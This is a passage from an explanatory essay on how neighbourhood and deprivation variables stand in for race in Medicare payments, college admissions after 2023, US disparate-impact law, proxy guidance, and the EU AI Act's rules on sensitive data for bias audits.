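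High home values do little to help renters and may even make them worse off. In 2024 Medicare changed the score to include each neighbourhood's rank within its state and whether the patient received help with the cost of medicines. Ranking within states makes comparisons between New York and Mississippi fairer, but it doesn't correct comparisons between New York City and cheaper towns in the same state.

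Unlike the kidney equation, payments have no single racial gap that a substitute could capture, but the two-area example gives an idea of what to expect. A payment of $30 for each patient in the poor area would average $24 per member of group A and $9 per member of group B. It would provide nothing for the 200 members of group A in the rich area, even if doctors there treated them worse than their neighbours. If expensive homes made the poor area look well off, neither group would receive anything.

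### College admissions after 2023

In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A college may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life, if the college connects it to that applicant's character or abilities. After the ruling, many colleges that wanted a diverse intake had reason to pay more attention to applicants' schools and neighbourhoods, which are the kind of variables that Tang and colleagues include in their model of admissions.

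The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, offered a tool called Landscape. It showed admissions officers information about each applicant's high school and neighbourhood, such as typical incomes, education levels and crime, and how the applicant's test score compared with other scores at the school. It did not include race.

*Admitting Students in Context* (2022), by Michael Bastedo and colleagues, describes field experiments with this kind of information at eight institutions. Admissions officers who had it tended to look more favourably on applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds. Zachary Mabel and colleagues (2022) studied 43 colleges that adopted Landscape and found that applicants from the most disadvantaged schools and neighbourhoods became about 5 percentage points more likely to be admitted. Enrolment hardly changed, perhaps because some of those admitted couldn't afford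 to attend or had better offers elsewhere.

These gains went to disadvantaged applicants, who are not always members of the racial groups that lost most from the ruling. In the Harvard case, for example, one estimate was that Black students would fall from 14% of the admitted class to 6% if Harvard ignored race and changed nothing else. In a simulation that gave a large preference to disadvantaged applicants and none to the children of alumni, donors and staff, Black students made up about 10%. These changes recovered about half of the 8-point loss, and some of that may have come from ending the family preferences.

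In the first class admitted after the ruling, the share of Black students fell to 5% at MIT, from about 13% in the preceding years, and stayed at 14% at Yale. The two universities differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which substitute works best.

The College Board withdrew Landscape in September 2025, saying that federal and state policy on the use of demographic and geographic information was changing. The tool had never included data on applicants' race, but that no longer seemed enough to keep it out of controversy.

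### Why disparate impact still starts with groups

US employment law is much of the reason auditors compare racial groups and sexes. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a person claiming disparate impact must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

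The first step normally requires group statistics. Federal law doesn't protect people for living in a poor neighbourhood, so an auditor who finds that a hiring tool rejects more applicants from poor neighbourhoods must also show that the rejections fall more heavily on a protected group, such as Black applicants, to establish a disparate impact.

Mechanism variables are more useful in the later steps. If a tool penalises long commutes, an auditor could test whether distance predicts how long employees stay, and whether a rule based on actual travel time would do less harm. These variables can also help establish what caused a disparity. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims but said that a racial imbalance is not enough by itself, and that the plaintiff must identify the policy that caused it.

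The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told agencies to give these claims the lowest enforcement priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close complaints that relied on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact parts of its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

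The order left Title VII in place, since only Congress can repeal it, so workers can still sue. But they now get less help from the government, and a single applicant rarely has access to the statistics that such a case needs. Published audits may therefore matter more now.

New York City still requires employers to publish the results of hiring audits by sex, race and ethnicity. An employer can add a comparison by neighbourhood but can't substitute it for the required categories. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit. Galdón-Clavell also notes that the Barcelona service would have looked fair in an audit of its overall hiring rates by gender. A law that specifies the groups to compare doesn't ensure that auditors look at each salary level or stage of hiring.

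### When a cause becomes a suspected proxy

In July 2025 the Justice Department published guidance for organisations that receive federal money, which include most American universities and hospitals. The guidance warns against what it calls unlawful proxies, meaning neutral criteria that an organisation uses as substitutes for race or sex. One example is recruiting from particular places or institutions because of their racial composition. Another is asking applicants to describe obstacles they have overcome, if the purpose is to favour people of a certain race. The guidance is not binding, but an organisation that ignores it may risk an investigation or the loss of its funding.

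The same variable, such as a deprivation index, could be lawful or open to challenge, depending mainly on why someone chose it. A hospital that opens a clinic in an area because patients there get late diagnoses has a reason that would apply whatever the residents' race. But if the hospital tried several variables and kept the one that directed the most help to Black patients, an opponent could argue that the variable was only a cover for race.

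Courts have so far been more permissive than the guidance. For one year Boston allocated most places at its selective public schools by zip code, giving each area a share and letting the poorest areas choose first. Parents sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the plan in 2023 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The Supreme Court also declined to hear a challenge to a selective high school in Virginia that reserved places for pupils from every middle school in its area. Neither refusal prevents the Court from taking a stricter view in a later case.

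Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and specifically from using zip codes as a stand-in for those groups. The law mainly guards against using neighbourhoods to exclude minorities, whereas the Justice Department is mainly concerned that organisations will use them to favour minorities. Either way, an employer that puts zip codes into a hiring model takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by using them only to check the results.

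Checking is safer because it doesn't change how anyone is treated, though it can still produce evidence against the organisation doing it. The correlation check that Tang and colleagues propose could help an organisation show that it had an independent reason for its choice, but it could also show that the organisation knew what the racial effect would be.

Opponents of racial preferences need group statistics too. In August 2025 Trump ordered the Education Department to collect more detailed admissions data from colleges, to check whether they were still considering race. Officials have to compare applicants of different races with similar grades and test scores, because they can't detect the use of race from the variables a college says it uses.

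### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European auditors face stricter limits on collecting data on race. However, the EU's AI Act, in its original form, allows companies that build high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to use special categories of data, including race, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must protect the data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

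An amendment to the Act took effect in July 2026. It came from a European Commission proposal to extend the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, such as a city employment service that buys its software. The amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk hiring systems until December 2, 2027, so some of the pressure to carry out these audits will come later than planned.

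The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't serve the purpose effectively. This makes mechanism variables legally relevant, because a company may have to consider whether less sensitive information would be enough. If a health service wants to know only whether patients in poor areas get late diagnoses, it can compare areas without asking about ethnicity. If it suspects that doctors treat patients from the same area differently, as in the version of the two-area example with a penalty on group A, comparing areas would not reveal the problem, and the service would have a good case for collecting ethnicity data.
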